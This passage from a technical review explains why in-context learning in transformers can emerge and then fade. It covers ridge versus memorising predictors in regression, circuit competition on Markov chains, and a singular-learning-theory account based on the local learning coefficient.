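The 2024 theory of Chan and colleagues does not involve shared circuits. Their model contains one predictor that recalls a label from the query alone and another that takes a weighted average of the labels in the context. A gate combines them:

prediction = s × recalled answer + (1 − s) × copied answer.

The share s can differ from input to input.

The previous section gave the theory's main result, that recall can eventually become more accurate than copying. More exactly, the avoidable loss from recall after n examples of a class is at most about

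(C − 1)/2 × log(n)/n,

where C is the number of possible labels. With ten labels, this is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. Copying cannot keep improving in this way because the theory limits how sharply attention can focus, so irrelevant labels always get some weight. In one setting that the researchers use as an illustration, with one irrelevant label out of eight, the loss from copying cannot fall below about 0.03.

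A network in training cannot measure its accuracy on future data, so the theory also has to explain how the gate finds the better predictor. Chan and colleagues use regret, the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed solution chosen in hindsight. Each new training example works as a small test, because the current weights do not yet reflect it. For common gradient methods, regret grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so the average regret per example shrinks towards zero and the gate comes to favour whichever predictor has done better on a given input. The analysis leaves out the difficulty of learning to copy, so it cannot explain why the small transformer got stuck on ICL-only data.

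The theory is most useful for predicting which strategy wins on a particular kind of data. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each example's label is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. Recalling the usual label then fails with probability q. Copying the label from the context fails when exactly one of the context and query labels is wrong, which has probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.1, copying fails 18% of the time and recall fails 10% of the time, so recall wins. But if the context and query labels are always wrong together, copying never fails, while recall still fails 10% of the time.

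Chan and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results on tasks that both strategies can solve perfectly. ICL persisted through millions of steps on artificial data with one labelled example, which was always relevant. On Omniglot data with two examples, one of them irrelevant, it declined after a few million steps but did not disappear. This difference fits the idea that irrelevant labels handicap copying. That idea does not fit another of their Omniglot experiments, in which the images were very noisy and the transformer lost ICL as the amount of training data grew, even though a network trained only to recall never became more accurate than one trained to copy.

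The researchers also fine-tuned a real language model, Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on eight made-up facts about where people live, such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then stated in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg. The original model always answered Kjheergg. The fine-tuned model did so for four of the eight people, gave the memorised city for two, and produced a garbled name for the other two. Stored answers can evidently override the context in a language model. But this effect came from training on new data, so it is closer to catastrophic forgetting than to a capability that fades while the data stay the same.

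### Circuits that learn at different speeds

In the one-layer transformer of Nguyen and Reddy, copying has to develop before the MLP memorises the labels. Learning to copy takes time proportional to N, the number of examples in the context, while memorising K items takes time that grows roughly as K^0.7. The number of items at which the network switches from memorising to copying should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. In their experiments the exponent was 1.41.

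With 100 examples in the context, this switch came at about 10,000 items. The MLP could memorise that many almost perfectly when trained alone, so a shortage of memory cannot explain the switch. Close to the threshold, about 250 runs differed only in their random seeds, yet some learned copying fairly early and others never did, with few cases in between.

The previous section described how ICL fades in this model when a penalty applies to the attention weights. The equation behind it is short. Once the network has learned to copy, the strength w of the copying circuit changes at the rate

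dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λw,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and c₃ measures how much error the memorised answers leave. It starts near 1 and shrinks as the MLP memorises. The two terms balance when we^w = c₃/λ. With λ = 0.001, the balance is at w = 5.2 when c₃ is 1, at 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01, and at 0.6 when c₃ is 0.001. Copying alone would then give the right label a probability of 99%, 85% and 64%. This resembles the toy model of Singh and colleagues, in which a constant pressure also removes ICL once the other strategy has taken away its support. Here, however, the pressure comes entirely from the weight penalty. Without one, w never falls and ICL stays.

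The three accounts differ in which observations they can explain:

| Observation | Singh and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Nguyen and Reddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL fades without a weight penalty | Explained | Explained if copying has the higher final error | Not explained |
| ICL fades sooner for common classes than for rare ones | Not addressed | Explained | Not addressed |
| A network struggles to learn ICL when nothing else works | Explained | Not addressed | Contrary to the theory |
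| Identical images in context and query make ICL last | Predicted by the toy model | Compatible, since copying becomes more accurate | Not addressed |
| Runs with different seeds end with different strategies | Not addressed | Not addressed | Explained |

Results on whether stored answers help or hinder ICL probably conflict because the networks are designed differently. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, memorising can only slow copying down. Each token contains both an item and its label, so a single attention head can copy without help from an earlier layer. In the two-layer network, images and labels are separate tokens, and ICL requires both layers to develop together. Progress towards CIWL can supply one of those layers.

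## How does a transformer trained on regression move from a general rule to memorised tasks?

In-context linear regression reveals a network's strategy more directly than the character-labelling task, where researchers have to infer it from tests that set one strategy against another. Exact formulas give the predictions of a perfect generaliser and a perfect memoriser, so researchers can measure how close a network comes to each at every checkpoint. With a medium-sized set of training tasks, transformers first approach the generaliser's predictions and then move towards the memoriser's.

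### The regression task

Each sequence has a hidden vector w, usually of eight numbers, and contains 16 pairs of an input x and an output y. The inputs are random vectors, and

y = w · x + noise,

where w · x means multiplying the matching elements of the two vectors and adding up the results. The transformer predicts every y from its x and the earlier pairs. The loss is the squared error averaged over all 16 predictions, so it covers guesses made with no examples as well as guesses made with 15.

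Before training, the experimenter draws a fixed pool of M hidden vectors from a normal distribution. Training uses only these vectors, and M is called the task diversity. An in-distribution test uses vectors from the pool, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses new vectors from the same normal distribution.

### Two ideal predictors

Both ideal predictors use the earlier pairs to form an estimate ŵ of the hidden vector, and then predict ŵ · x.

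Ridge regression is the generalizing solution. Its estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the earlier inputs, y lists their outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with a pull towards zero, which matters less as examples accumulate. The pool does not appear in the formula.

The memorizing solution is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. It is a weighted average of the vectors in the pool:

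ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Eᵢ is the total squared error that the vector wᵢ makes on the earlier pairs, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. A vector that fits those pairs badly gets almost no weight.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, derived both formulas for this task. dMMSE has the lowest possible expected loss on the pool, and ridge has the lowest on new vectors. Both are Bayesian estimates, and they differ only in their priors. Ridge's prior allows any vector from the normal distribution, while dMMSE's allows only the M vectors in the pool.

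dMMSE still depends on the context, because it needs the examples to work out which stored vector is in use. A network that moves from ridge to dMMSE therefore does not stop using its input. It loses the ability to learn a task that is not in the pool.

### An example with two training tasks

Suppose w is a single number, the pool contains only −1 and 1, and σ² is 0.25. The two estimates then simplify to

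ridge: ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

dMMSE: ŵ = tanh(Σxy / 0.25),

where Σ adds up the earlier examples and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every input be 1 and let the noise happen to be zero. The table gives the estimates for a task from the pool (w = 1) and for a new task between the two training tasks (w = 0.5).

| Examples seen | Ridge, w = 1 | dMMSE, w = 1 | Ridge, w = 0.5 | dMMSE, w = 0.5 |
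|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

dMMSE is almost exactly right on the training task after one example. Its estimate is wrong on the new task, and more examples only bring it closer to 1, the best fit in the pool, instead of the true value. Ridge gets closer to the truth on both tasks with more examples.

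The advantage of dMMSE over ridge on the training task also shrinks as the number of examples grows. Ridge's squared error is 0.04 after one example but about 0.0002 after 16. In the eight-dimensional task, the predictors also differ most over the first few pairs, before the examples determine w. Most of the training benefit of memorising comes from these early predictions.

Raventós and colleagues ran a similar test on real transformers, using new vectors halfway between two from the pool. A network trained on 32 tasks made the same errors as dMMSE. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge.

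### More training can help or harm

Earlier experiments had used a new vector for every training sequence, and the transformers had learned ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues instead limited the number of tasks, training eight-layer transformers for 500,000 steps on pools of different sizes. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks ended up close to dMMSE. With larger pools they moved towards ridge regression, which made them better on new tasks but left their training loss above the minimum.

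The researchers then trained on two and four times as many sequences. The extra training moved the networks away from ridge below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge above it. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of steps or the number of sequences per step.

One possible explanation is that networks trained on large pools of tasks memorise them too, but imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector in the dMMSE formula with a small spread of vectors around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better than this smoothed formula.

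The threshold rose only moderately with task difficulty, from about 16,000 tasks in eight dimensions to about 65,000 in 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. This fits the finding that weight decay protects in-context learning (ICL) of character labels, although here it also made the predictions worse. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold of only about 2,900 tasks, and adding layers or width raised the threshold.

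The smaller network also provided early evidence of transience, because below the threshold its predictions approached ridge and then moved away. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the time to closest approach grew with pool size M, roughly as M^0.47, so a pool four times as large took about twice as long.

### The loss on new tasks falls and then rises

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, examined this reversal more closely and called it "forgetting". They trained the same kind of eight-layer network on pools of 2 to about a million tasks and tracked its loss on new tasks. Its loss on tasks from the pool was close to zero for every pool size.

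| Tasks in the pool | Loss on new tasks during training | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never improves | dMMSE |
| 16 to 64 | Improves somewhat, then worsens | dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | Falls to the level of ridge, then rises | Between the two |
| 4,096 or more | Falls to the level of ridge and stays there | Ridge |

The pattern appeared at every model size and learning rate that Panwar and colleagues tried. It was stronger when the vectors had more dimensions. With pools of 256 to 2,048 tasks, larger networks lost more of their ability on new tasks.

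Panwar and colleagues saw no forgetting with 4,096 tasks, yet Raventós and colleagues found a threshold at least four times as high for a network of the same design. These results can both be right, because Panwar and colleagues looked for a rise in the loss within one run, while Raventós and colleagues compared runs of different lengths. With 8,000 tasks, for example, a network might show no visible forgetting in 500,000 steps but some after longer training.

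### Following the detour

Carroll and colleagues studied the transition in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They trained one network on each of 23 task pools, which held from 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one on an unlimited supply of tasks. All the networks started with the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps. Each pool contained all the smaller ones, so every network trained on the first task.

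Carroll and colleagues call the pattern "transient ridge". It was clearest for pools of 16 to 128 tasks, where the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. With 6 or 8 tasks the loss dipped only partially, and with 182 or 256 it rose only partially. At the end of training, networks with up to 128 tasks behaved like dMMSE and networks with 362 or more behaved like ridge. Those with 182 and 256 tasks ended up between the two predictors, and their training loss was still falling very slowly. Performance on new tasks peaked at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128. The network with 128 tasks spent about 90% of its training past its peak.

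The loss on new tasks cannot show whether a network also takes a detour on the tasks it trains on. To find out, Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data with many dimensions:

1. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all based on the first task, and recorded its 16 predictions for each. This describes a checkpoint by 8,192 numbers, or one point in a space of 8,192 dimensions.
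2. They pooled the points from all the runs, with 2,203 checkpoints per run, and subtracted the average.
3. PCA then found the direction in which the points vary most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation.
4. Plotting each checkpoint along these two directions turns a training run into a curve on a flat map. Ridge and the dMMSE predictors can go on the same map, although they played no part in choosing the directions.

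The first direction mostly follows a network's progress on the shared task. The second roughly separates ridge from dMMSE, even though the analysis used neither. Networks with small pools move straight to dMMSE on the map. As the pool grows, the curves bend further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. Above the threshold, the curves go to ridge and stay there. The detour therefore affects predictions on a training task as well as on new ones.

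The map's two directions capture only 27.5% of the total variation, so two checkpoints that look close together may be far apart in the other dimensions. PCA can also produce smooth curves with turning points from a random walk, so a bend on the map is weak evidence by itself. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because the bends coincide with the turning points in the loss on new tasks. They also measured the distance from each predictor in the full space, a measurement that does not depend on the map.

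### Why does the general rule sometimes survive?

Carroll and colleagues attribute the detour to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. On this account, enough training should eventually favour dMMSE because its training loss is lower, yet networks above the threshold stay with ridge.

The networks may be too small to implement dMMSE for a large pool. Smaller networks have lower thresholds in both sets of experiments, which supports this explanation. But 362 vectors of eight numbers contain only 2,896 numbers, while Carroll and colleagues' network has 2.65 million parameters. If capacity is the limit, the difficulty is probably in comparing the examples with so many vectors rather than in storing the vectors.

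Training may also have been too short. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times as long, for 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. However, they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which makes late changes less likely. Carroll and colleagues raise a third possibility, that networks become less able to change as training goes on. In similar networks, many internal weights shrink towards zero at roughly the stage when a network with a large pool would have to move away from ridge.

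Networks above the threshold may also have ended up in a different region of weight space from those below it. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite pool with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks. The averaged network performed almost as well as the originals when the pool had at least about 8,000 tasks, but much worse when the pool was smaller. Networks trained on large pools therefore seem to end up near the solution found by networks trained on unlimited tasks.

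Newer experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the general rule would last forever. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift towards memorising in regression, in classification and in a task where the network sees balls drawn from one of many urns and predicts the next ball. In the urn task, even networks trained on many urns drifted slowly towards the memorising solution, and the time until memorising took over grew more than proportionally with the number of urns. This suggests that some general rules that look permanent are fading too slowly to notice, although Wurgaft and colleagues add that the time could become infinite once the two solutions make nearly the same predictions.

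*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) points instead to a real limit on memorisation. It covers networks trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the current symbol sets the odds for the next one. With more than about 256 chains in the training data, the networks memorised only some of them. A straight-line extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none beyond about 5,000.

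Whether the general rule fades depends on the statistical properties of the task pool as well as its size. Turnbull and Simon trained transformers on 256 regression tasks, few enough that the general rule fades with an ordinary pool. When they adjusted the pool to remove its kurtosis, a statistical departure from the normal distribution, the network kept the general rule throughout training.

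## How do competing algorithms succeed one another on Markov chains?

In the regression task, a transformer's predictions move from a general rule towards memorised tasks, but we cannot tell from predictions alone what has changed inside the network. Researchers have found the circuits behind a similar shift in transformers trained on Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. With fewer than about 94 chains in the training data, the network memorises them and never learns the best general rule. With more, it learns that rule and later loses it, although beyond roughly 7,000 chains it may keep the rule permanently. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation.

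### The task

A transition matrix lists the probability of each next state for each current state. A chain with two states, A and B, might have this one:

| Current state | Next state is A | Next state is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A two-state Markov chain that usually alternates might produce "A B A B B A". In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used chains with ten states. Before training, they drew between 4 and 2,048 random transition matrices, each defining one chain, and they generated a new sequence from one of these chains for every training example. A two-layer transformer read each sequence of 512 states and predicted every next state, without being told which chain had produced the sequence.

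Task diversity is measured by the number of chains, K, as it is by the number of hidden vectors in regression. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses sequences from new random matrices.

### Four strategies

A network can memorise the K matrices and work out which one is in use, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either way, it can rely on how often single states occur or on how often one state follows another. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy) gives the four combinations short names.

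Suppose the training data contain the alternating chain above and a second chain that stays in its current state 90% of the time. The network has seen "A B A".

| Strategy | Basis of the prediction | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state has occurred in the sequence | 0.40 |
| 2-Gen | What has followed the current state in the sequence | 0.67 |
| 1-Mem | Stored matrices, weighted by how well they fit the single-state frequencies | 0.50 |
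| 2-Mem | Stored matrices, weighted by how well they fit the pairs | 0.89 |

The pair-based generalizing solution, 2-Gen, uses the formula

(times B has followed A + 1) / (times any state has followed A + number of states).

B has followed A once, so the estimate is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.67. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate moderate while there is little evidence.

The pair-based memorizing solution, 2-Mem, first weights each chain by how likely it is to have produced the sequence. The sequence switches state twice, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the alternating chain and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the other. The weights are 0.81/0.82 = 0.988 and 0.01/0.82 = 0.012, so the predicted probability of another switch is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.89. The single-state version, 1-Mem, cannot distinguish the chains, because both spend half their time in each state.

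If the sequence does come from the alternating chain, the true probability is 0.9, and 2-Mem's estimate is almost right after three states. If it comes from a new chain that switches 60% of the time, 2-Gen's estimate approaches 0.6 as the sequence grows, while 2-Mem's settles on 0.9 because the alternating chain is the better fit of its two options.

The same trade-off exists in the full task. For 128 chains with ten states, Gibson and colleagues calculated that 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to do comparably well. Their networks mostly trained on sequences of 256 states, so memorising could lower the training loss considerably. On new chains, more context can even make a memorising network worse, because the network ends up relying on one stored matrix instead of a safer blend. Park and colleagues point out that with ten states,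 a new matrix is usually closer to the average of all the training matrices than to any one of them.

### Single states first, then pairs

A network normally uses a simpler strategy before it learns 2-Gen. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new random chain for every training sequence, so their networks had no fixed set of chains to memorise. The networks first treated all states as equally likely, then used single-state frequencies. During this second stage, their loss stayed nearly level for a long time, then dropped abruptly as they began to use pairs of states.

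The drop came when a statistical induction head formed. This version estimates the transition probabilities by averaging over the states that followed all earlier occurrences of the current state, rather than copying from just one.

The single-state phase seems to delay the networks' use of pairs. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains whose single-state frequencies carried no information, the networks learned to use pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. No capability fades in this early succession, because 2-Gen predicts both old and new chains better than 1-Gen does.

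Gibson and colleagues explain the sudden drop with a simplified transformer whose behaviour depends mainly on two quantities: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer attends to matches. Neither helps much without the other, so the loss is nearly flat while both are close to zero. Weak regularities in the data still increase both. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which rewards attention to the previous state. Once both quantities are large enough, the loss falls steeply.

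To test this, they removed that regularity from the data. As the theory predicted, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. When the full transformer learns 2-Gen, it takes about the same number of steps regardless of the number of chains. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, and this difference determines which strategy comes next.

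### Generalisation appears and then fades

With 128 chains, Park and colleagues saw the error drop on both training chains and new ones at about step 600, when the induction head formed. The error on training chains then kept falling, while the error on new chains rose again. This happened mainly with 32 to 1,024 chains.

To find out which strategies the network was using, they described its predictions as a mixture:

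prediction = w₁ × 1-Gen + w₂ × 2-Gen + w₃ × 1-Mem + w₄ × 2-Mem.

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. At each checkpoint, Park and colleagues chose the weights that best matched the network's predictions on training chains, and the match was almost perfect. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen and then, after about step 1,000, gradually to 2-Mem. The same weights predicted the error on new chains, including its late rise, even though they were fitted only on training chains.

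The network's weights gave some support to this description. In the late memorising phase, but not in the 2-Gen phase, Park and colleagues found MLP neurons whose outputs matched particular rows of the training matrices.

The order of the strategies depends on the design of the network and the data:

- **Position encoding.** With a different way of encoding positions, a network trained on 128 chains relied on 1-Mem for a long time before it used either pair-based strategy.
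- **Width.** Token vectors four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for 2-Gen to appear 16-fold, to 1,024. All the networks had the same computing budget, so the wider one trained for fewer steps. Park and colleagues conclude that wider networks memorise relatively faster.
- **Number of states.** With only two states, the matrices are so easy to memorise that 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

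Even if a mixture of strategies fits the model's outputs, the model could be using a single mechanism that changes gradually. To establish that the strategies are separate, researchers had to look for the circuits that implement them.

### The circuits behind the two strategies

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in a two-layer transformer with attention and an MLP in each layer. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Only a few connections mattered in each phase, and each of the four strategies relied on a different set.

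The 2-Gen circuit is the statistical induction head. The 2-Mem circuit, which they call a task recognition head, works in four steps:

1. The first attention layer adds information about the previous state to each state.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result is a task vector, which indicates which chain produced the sequence.
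4. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities for the next one.

In symbols,

φ = average of λ(previous state, state), and prediction = ψ(current state, φ),

where φ is the task vector, λ is the work of the first two steps and ψ is the work of the last. The first MLP is essential. If the network just added up a vector for each state in the pair, the average would preserve how often each state occurred but not which states followed each other.

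A patching test confirmed the role of the task vector in a network trained on 128 chains. The researchers saved the task vectors from sequences of one chain and inserted them while the network processed sequences from another. The network still started from the current state of the sequence it was processing, but it predicted the next state with the transition probabilities of the chain the task vector came from. A separate test showed that the task vectors encoded which training chain was likely rather than the pair frequencies themselves.

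The change from 2-Gen to 2-Mem occurs in the second layer, which switches from looking for matches to averaging over the sequence. The first layer attends to the previous state under both strategies. In the character-labelling network of Singh and colleagues, the second layer stayed the same while the first stopped attending to the previous token.

A task recognition head can generalise rather than memorise, so finding one in a network is not enough to conclude that the network has memorised its tasks. A simplified version of this circuit learned to generalise without an induction head when the training chains were diverse enough and the task vector had at least about 100 numbers, enough for all the probabilities in a ten-state matrix.

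### A race at the lower threshold

All of Gibson and colleagues' networks began with 1-Gen, but they then took different paths:

| Number of training chains | Order of strategies | Evidence for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, 1-Mem, 2-Mem | Measured |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 2-Mem | Lower limit measured, upper limit extrapolated |
| Above about 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen | Extrapolated |

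The researchers found the lower threshold by searching for the smallest number of chains at which an induction head formed within 10,000 steps. At the threshold, the result depended on the random seed. In most of 64 runs that each used 94 chains and differed only in the seed, the network either learned 2-Gen early or had still not learned it after 50,000 steps. The threshold also depends on the set-up, since Park and colleagues saw 2-Gen with as few as 64 chains.

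Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to kinetic competition, a race between circuits that learn at different speeds. They describe the network's prediction with a gating equation,

p = g × p_Gen + (1 − g) × p_Mem,

where p_Gen and p_Mem are the probabilities that the 2-Gen and 1-Mem circuits give to the state that actually comes next, and g is the share of the prediction that comes from 2-Gen. Training changes the gate in proportion to the difference between the two:

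change in g ∝ p_Gen − p_Mem.

The circuit that currently predicts better therefore gains influence. It also gets more of the training signal, because each circuit's share, g or 1 − g, scales the signal that reaches it. If the half-formed 2-Gen circuit gives the correct state a probability of 0.15 and 1-Mem gives it 0.3, the gate moves towards 1-Mem. Once g has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the factor scaling 2-Gen's signal is a tenth of what it was. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits learn, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have predicted better.

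1-Mem develops before the induction head can form when there are few chains, but the induction head forms first when there are many. This idea extends the work of Nguyen and Reddy, whose one-layer network also learned to copy only if it did so before memorising the labels.

Two interventions tested this explanation:

- **Slowing down 2-Gen.** The researchers reduced the training signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal strength, without changing how the network makes predictions. They also trained for ten times as many steps to compensate for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled.
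- **Speeding up memorising.** They gave the second MLP the true identity of the chain, so the network no longer had to work it out. The threshold rose about tenfold.

Both results are consistent with a race between the circuits, and in separate checks each intervention had little effect on the circuit it was not meant to change. Slowing down 2-Gen is the cleaner test, because it leaves the network's capacity unchanged. Supplying the identity of the chain makes memorising easier as well as faster, so a theory based on limited capacity could also predict a higher threshold. The next section covers Bayesian accounts of the same data, which explain the order in which the strategies appear by their accuracy and complexity.

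### A possible limit on memorising

A race can explain why 2-Gen forms first, but not why it would last. 2-Mem has a lower training loss if the network can carry it out, so it should eventually replace 2-Gen even if memorising is slow. This happens between the two thresholds, where 2-Gen is temporary.

Gibson and colleagues measured how long 2-Gen lasted, from its appearance until the training loss fell below that of a perfect 2-Gen predictor. A network can reach such a loss only by memorising. The duration grew with the number of chains K and roughly followed a power law:

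duration ∝ 1 / (7,000 − K)².

Under this law, halving the distance to the threshold of 7,000 chains makes the general rule last four times as long. Going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains would therefore quadruple the duration, and at 7,000 it would become infinite. The threshold and the exponent of about 2 both come from fitting a curve to the measured durations.

The other estimate, the limit of about 5,000 chains from the previous section, depends on two extrapolations. The first projects what fraction each network would memorise with more training, and the second extends a straight line through those fractions. The two estimates roughly agree, but they come from the same kind of network and both assume that a trend continues.

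The proposed cause of the upper threshold is a limit on how many chains the task recognition head can store and retrieve. Such a limit is plausible because a ten-state matrix contains 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains contain 630,000, while the network has only about 91,000 weights. This comparison does not determine the threshold, because a network might store the chains imprecisely and still do better than 2-Gen.

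To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that contained only the parts of the task recognition head and could not form an induction head. They measured the number of chains at which it stopped outperforming the 2-Gen formula on the training data. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the second MLP reduced this number about tenfold, while changing the depth of the first MLP made almost no difference. Larger task vectors raised the number steeply. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in turning a task vector into the right probabilities than in recognising the chain. This supports the capacity hypothesis, but only for the smaller network.

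Longer training also moves the boundary between the strategies in larger networks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments with six-layer transformers on eight-state chains, including some in which the next state depends on several earlier ones. The number of chains needed for generalisation rose slightly in every case between 30,000 and 100,000 training steps. A network trained on just enough chains to generalise at 30,000 steps could therefore no longer do so at 100,000.

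## Does training trade simplicity for accuracy as it goes on?

In the Markov chain experiments, a race between circuits determined which strategy a network learned first. A more general proposal is that training favours simple solutions at first, such as a general rule, and accurate but complex ones later, such as memorised tasks. Panwar and colleagues had suggested that a bias towards simplicity lets the general rule emerge, but this does not explain why the rule later fades. Carroll and colleagues argue that it fades because the balance between loss and complexity shifts as training goes on.

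### The free-energy formula

Carroll and colleagues take their formula from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. The theory describes Bayesian inference, in which the learner does not settle on one set of weights. Instead, it gives every possible setting a probability proportional to

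prior × exp(−n × loss),

where n is the number of training examples and the prior is the setting's probability before any data. To compare two solutions, one adds up this quantity over the region of weights around each. The negative logarithm of the total is the region's free energy, and the region with the lower free energy is the more probable one. When n is large,

free energy ≈ n × ℓ + λ × log n.

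Here ℓ is the average loss per example for the solution at the centre of the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures the solution's complexity.

Barez and colleagues define the LLC, λ, through the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the disc becomes a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is only 1/2. Directions in which the weights can move freely therefore lower the LLC. In a model with no such directions, the LLC is half the number of weights. Carroll and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of effective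 parameter count.

The log n in the formula comes from the same volume. With n examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have almost no probability. The remaining region has a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. A complex solution is at a disadvantage because few of the weights around it work almost as well.

### When the preference flips

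Suppose the general rule's loss is 0.01 higher than that of the memorising solution, but its LLC is 50 lower. The general rule is then more probable as long as

50 × log n > 0.01 × n.

At n = 10,000, the left side is 461 and the right side is 100, so the general rule is strongly preferred. The two sides are equal, at about 545, near n = 54,500. At n = 100,000, they are 576 and 1,000, so the memorising solution is preferred. The preference flips because the penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n.

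| Loss gap | LLC gap | Preference flips near n = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 25,400 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 25,400 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 54,500 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 116,700 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 116,700 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 670,800 |

The crossover point depends only on the ratio of the LLC gap to the loss gap. Doubling the LLC gap or halving the loss gap slightly more than doubles the crossover point.

In the regression task, increasing the number of training tasks, M, should shrink the accuracy advantage of the memorising solution (dMMSE) over the general rule (ridge) and give dMMSE more vectors to store. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected three cases. With few tasks, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so training should approach ridge first. With many tasks, dMMSE is only slightly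 more accurate and much more complex, so training should end before the network switches from ridge to dMMSE. Their networks showed all three patterns.

### Measuring complexity in trained networks

The courses of the runs fit the explanation, but Carroll and colleagues also needed to check that the loss and the LLC really change with M in the way it assumes. They estimated the LLC of each fully trained network by letting its weights wander:

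1. Start from the final weights.
2. Take a small gradient step on a batch of 1,024 sequences, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards the start.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times, discard the first 2,500 steps, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Do the same in eight independent chains.

The estimate is

λ ≈ 30 × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start).

If moving the weights raises the loss by 2, for example, the estimate is 60. Near a simple solution, the weights can move far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

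The LLC depends on the design of the network, so the ideal formulas for ridge and dMMSE have no LLC. Carroll and colleagues instead used networks trained on few tasks to represent dMMSE and networks trained on many tasks to represent ridge. Most of their predictions held. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors shrank as the number of tasks, M, grew. The LLC of the dMMSE networks rose with M and overtook that of the ridge networks at about the value of M where the detour through ridge begins. Three smaller versions of the network gave similar results.

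The LLC of the dMMSE networks, however, stopped rising above M = 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks implement dMMSE only partially. The plateau complicates the explanation because it covers much of the range where the detour is clearest. The network trained on 128 tasks took more than four times as long as the one trained on 32 to reach its best performance on new tasks. If complexity did not increase between the two, the shrinking loss gap would have to account for the whole delay.

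The evidence also has gaps on either side of this range. With few tasks, some of the wandering chains had not settled by the end. With many tasks, the networks never reach dMMSE, so its complexity there is an assumption.

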